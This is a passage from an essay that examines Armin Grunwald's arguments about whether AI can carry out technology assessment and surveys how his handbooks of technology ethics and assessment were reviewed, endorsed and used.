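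### Grunwald on AI in 2026

Grunwald discusses AI most directly in the interview with Frigo. Frigo asks what it means to be a human thinker in a world "dominated by AI", and Grunwald objects to the wording. He sees AI as a fast calculating machine whose strength is sophisticated statistics, and argues that it can't dominate anything by itself because it has no will or intentions. In his view, people who say that AI dominates have handed their own decisions over to it, and he regards them as responsible for this rather than as victims of the technology.

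He adds that talk of AI dominance hides the companies and people who build these systems for profit, security or competitive advantage, and he mentions Silicon Valley firms in particular. People who fear AI may forget to ask what its owners are doing. He connects this with technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own laws, which he calls an ideology of the powerful.

The argument about responsibility is convincing, but the argument about will is a weaker reply to fears of losing control, because a system can become uncontrollable without having a will. A trading program can cause a market crash without wanting anything, and control depends on whether people notice in time and can stop it. Grunwald's point about the companies is compatible with this concern and even makes it more pressing. A company that releases a system it can't reliably control is responsible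 for the consequences, but identifying the responsible party doesn't restore control.

Frigo then asks whether AI could carry out technology assessment. Grunwald accepts that a chatbot can give a reasonable answer about the consequences of gene editing, but he regards this as a simulation of assessment. He gives four reasons of unequal strength.

His first reason is that AI works with data from the past and can only extend the patterns it finds there, whereas humans can think without such data or even against them. Results from late 2026 contradict this as a general claim about AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This statement about the limits of efficient calculation had been an open problem since the late 1970s. In December, Anthropic published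 a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The AI-found argument constructs a counterexample, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*. No one had found these arguments before, so the models can't have copied them from old data.

Grunwald could reply that mathematics is a special case. A proof follows from accepted axioms and a computer can check it, while nobody can check a forecast about society until the events happen. This is a fair point, and the proofs don't show that AI is good at predicting the social effects of a new technology. But Grunwald says elsewhere in the interview that human assessors have no data from the future either and often have to rely on scientific models and theories. The lack of such data therefore can't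 by itself explain why humans can assess technology and AI can't.

His second reason, participation, doesn't depend on how capable AI is. A model can plausibly describe what farmers think about a new pesticide, but the farmers have taken no part. If they haven't heard of the product yet, the data can't include their views on it. They might also change their minds after talking to beekeepers. Even a perfect prediction of their answers wouldn't give them a say in the assessment, and giving them a say is part of the purpose of participation. The same argument applies to a human expert who guesses what farmers want, but not to using software to translate or organize a discussion among real farmers, as Riousset and colleagues propose.

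Grunwald's third reason is about relevance. He says AI selects information mainly by how often it occurs, whereas assessors who scan the horizon for new developments look for weak signals. Riousset and colleagues are more hopeful, since they list detecting weak signals among the things digital methods can support. Researchers could test this disagreement by giving a system only the documents available before some past development and seeing whether it picks out the early signs better than human experts did.

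The fourth reason is traceability. Grunwald describes AI systems as black boxes whose results nobody can trace back to the input data. He argues that the quality of an assessment depends largely on the quality of the process, so nobody can judge the result without a traceable process. He asks who would do the checking, and whether it would be another AI.

The mathematical results weaken part of this argument, since people can check a written proof without knowing how the model found it. Critics could likewise examine an AI-written ethical argument step by step. But an assessment also depends on choices that may not be visible in the finished text, such as which options the assessors dropped and whose objections they left out. A parliament can ask its assessment office to account for those choices. A model can also produce an explanation on request, but it may not match what led to the result.

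Grunwald welcomes AI as an additional tool for technology assessment, for improving the evidence, simulating possible futures and learning from advanced statistics. An assessment office could, for example, have a model search thousands of documents for possible side effects. Its staff would record why they pursued some and dropped others, and put the remaining questions to the people concerned.

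## How the volumes were received

Independent reviews of the three volumes are scarce. The clearest example is *Book review* (2026), which reviews the English handbook in *Science, Technology and Society* (volume 31, issue 2, pages 393–395). The journal put it online on 1 March 2026, 16 months after the book came out. The listing has no reviewer's name or summary, so it doesn't show what the reviewer thought of the book.

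The publisher describes the *Handbook of Technology Assessment* as a "comprehensive overview" of the practices, theories, methods and cultures of technology assessment "across the globe".

### How comprehensive the English handbook is

The book covers practices, theories and methods, and some subjects, such as participation, appear in all three of these large parts. Lars Klüver writes about participatory TA as a field of practice, Pierre Delvenne and Céline Parotte review theories of democracy, and Phil Macnaghten covers participation as a technique. But the three chapters are far apart, starting on pages 64, 259 and 366. A civil servant planning a citizens' panel would probably want all of them, and would have to work out most of the connections alone.

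The eight chapters on methods are varied. Four treat assessment as a process, with subjects such as evaluation and the transfer of knowledge, and the other four present techniques: participation, foresight, digital methods and the interpretation of texts. Calculation is less visible in the chapter titles, none of which mentions cost-benefit analysis or life-cycle assessment (the calculation of a product's environmental burden), although the chapters on evaluation and systems analysis would be natural places for both.

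The *Handbook of Technology Assessment* was evidently not meant mainly for general readers. It belongs to a series of research handbooks in science and technology studies, and the Australian bookseller Booktopia sells the hardback for 730.40 Australian dollars, which few private readers will pay. At least one chapter is free online.

Readability matters more in technology assessment (TA) than in most academic fields, because politicians and the public are supposed to use the results. Yet the subtitle of Douglas Robinson's chapter on constructive TA includes the phrase "the reflexive co-evolution of technology and society". This roughly means that technology and society shape each other and that the people involved should be aware of this while it happens. The idea is simple enough to explain to a parliamentary committee, but the subtitle won't encourage many of its members to read the chapter.

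The regional chapters only partly support the claim to cover the globe. Five of the eight are about Asia, Africa and Latin America, but all eight together fill about 75 pages, a sixth of the main text. The United States gets 11 pages, all of Africa and all of Latin America get about ten each, and China gets eight, the fewest of all. South Korea, Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Australia have no chapter.

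European and American experience also dominates elsewhere in the book. All seven technology case studies are by authors based in Europe or the United States, mostly in Germany and the Netherlands. The book has no case study of how an Indian or Brazilian institution assessed genome editing, for example, only general chapters on those countries or their regions.

Some of this imbalance comes from the field itself. European parliaments have had assessment offices for decades, while the chapter on Africa, by John Ouma Mugabe and Josephine Kaviti Musango, has "capacity needs" in its title. An editor can't commission a long account of assessments that were never carried out. This explanation works less well for China, because Lei Huang and colleagues call their chapter a systematic review, which collects existing studies by a set procedure, so there must have been studies to collect.

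The choice of new technologies is limited too. Chatbots, autonomous vehicles, genome editing and climate engineering are fairly recent subjects, but nuclear power and industrial production are old, and no chapter title mentions quantum computing, neurotechnology or synthetic biology. Any printed handbook has this problem. The authors finished their chapters before October 2024, and AI in particular has changed a great deal since then. New editions are slow to fix this, since eight years passed between the two German ones.

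### AI in the publisher's description

The publisher lists AI first among the book's fields, followed by climate engineering, healthcare and work. The last three each correspond to a case study, but the book has no general chapter on AI. "AI" probably refers to the chapter on chatbots, and perhaps also to the one on vehicles.

Buyers who expect a survey of the ethics of AI may therefore be disappointed. In their abstract, van Est and colleagues do not mention biased software or the difficulty of seeing how such software reaches its results, two concerns that appear in Rieder's chapter on big data in the 2021 German edition. However, they promise to discuss "various social, ethical" and anthropological issues without listing them all, and their ten-page chapter could easily cover bias.

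The English handbook has no chapter titled "Algorithmic Bias" or anything close to it. Rieder's chapter is a safer choice for a seminar on the subject, but it is in German.

### Reviews of the German editions

Reviews of the two German editions are even harder to find. Somebody seems to have reviewed Grunwald's 2013 edition, since its record in RelBib, a bibliography for the study of religion, has a link marked "Review". The record does not include the reviewer's name, the journal or the verdict. Journal reviews of the second edition seem to be scarcer still. This is too little evidence to say how German philosophers, theologians or engineers judged either book.

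*Update und Kompendium* (Kamp 2021) reviews the separate German handbook on technology assessment, which Grunwald co-edited. It is easy to mistake for a review of the second edition of the ethics handbook, because it was published in December 2021, a few months after that edition came out. The review appeared in TATuP, a journal for technology assessment and so an obvious place to review the handbook on that subject rather than the one on ethics.

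The format of the German editions may partly explain why they received few reviews. Few people could judge 92 short entries on subjects as far apart as feminist philosophy and 3D printing, and most readers look up one entry at a time. Journals also have less reason to review a second edition when about four-fifths of its chapters come from the first. The small number of reviews is therefore weak evidence that scholars thought poorly of the books.

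### Endorsements

On its page for the English *Handbook of Technology Assessment*, the publisher quotes four well-known scholars: Andrew Stirling of Sussex University, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University, and Carl Mitcham of the Colorado School of Mines. Publishers select such statements to sell books, and none of these contains a criticism. Booktopia reprints all four under the heading "Industry Reviews", which could lead customers to think they are independent.

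Guston and Mitcham mostly praise the book's breadth. Guston calls the contributors a "who's who" of the field, and Mitcham thinks nobody will be able to write on the subject without referring to the volume. The contents list is better evidence of breadth than either compliment. If most of the leading people in a small field have written for the book, as Guston's phrase suggests, a journal will struggle to find an expert reviewer who has no connection with it.

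Sarewitz writes that modern societies have largely failed to take the governance of technological change seriously, and that the handbook collects the intellectual building blocks for doing better. Stirling argues that the important questions about the direction of innovation have more to do with values, interests and politics than with technical expertise. He sees the core challenge of technology assessment as balancing the powerful interests that currently shape innovation.

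Stirling's view of values is close to Grunwald's, but Stirling expects more of assessors. Grunwald's honest broker leaves the choice to democratic institutions. An assessor who tries to balance powerful interests has to make a political judgement about which interests are too powerful. In practice, both views can support the same action, such as adding an option that a strong industry would have preferred to leave out. They differ when parliament has heard all the options and still follows the industry. Grunwald's broker would have done the job, but Stirling would have reason to think that the assessment had failed.

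### Signs of use

The best sign of demand for the German handbook is that Metzler published it twice. The publisher is unlikely to have commissioned 19 new chapters for the second edition without expecting it to sell. The bookseller Schweitzer lists Grunwald's first edition, which cost €109.99, as sold out. This is weaker evidence because the listing does not give the size of the print run, which may have been small.

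Two German reading lists include the book. *Ethics of technology*, a list by the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), puts the second edition (2021) first among nine general titles. The order is neither alphabetical nor chronological, so the compilers may have put it first as a recommendation. It is also the most recent of the nine, and the next newest dates from 2016. A separate section on the bioeconomy includes a work from 2022, so the centre was still updating the page after the second edition appeared.

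The other list, *Literatur & Links*, is for schoolteachers and comes from Lehrerfortbildung BW, the teacher-training service of the state of Baden-Württemberg. It includes the 2013 edition among its scholarly works, along with Grunwald's introduction to technology assessment. The list is undated but cites a magazine issue from 2014, so it can't be older than that. Metzler had named teachers among the intended readers, and the list shows that the book came to the attention of people who train them, though not whether any teacher used it in a lesson.

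The library of the Technisches Museum in Vienna holds one copy of Grunwald and Hillerbrand's second edition. This fits the publisher's aim of reaching Austria as well as Germany, but it doesn't show how much the book is read.

The economics database RePEc lists no citations for the English *Handbook of Technology Assessment* or its chatbot chapter, but this is not evidence that scholars have ignored the book. The chapter's page was last updated in July 2025, less than nine months after publication, when few articles citing the book could have gone through peer review. RePEc also covers mainly economics, while most scholars likely to cite a handbook of technology assessment publish in other fields.

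It is unclear whether any AI safety researcher has engaged with the volumes. None of the four endorsers is known mainly for work on AI safety, and the two reading lists are for people interested in ethics and for teachers. Language is a barrier to the German editions, since most AI safety research appears in English. It doesn't explain a lack of interest in the 2024 book, if there is one, and a better explanation would be that none of the book's chapter titles refers to loss of control.
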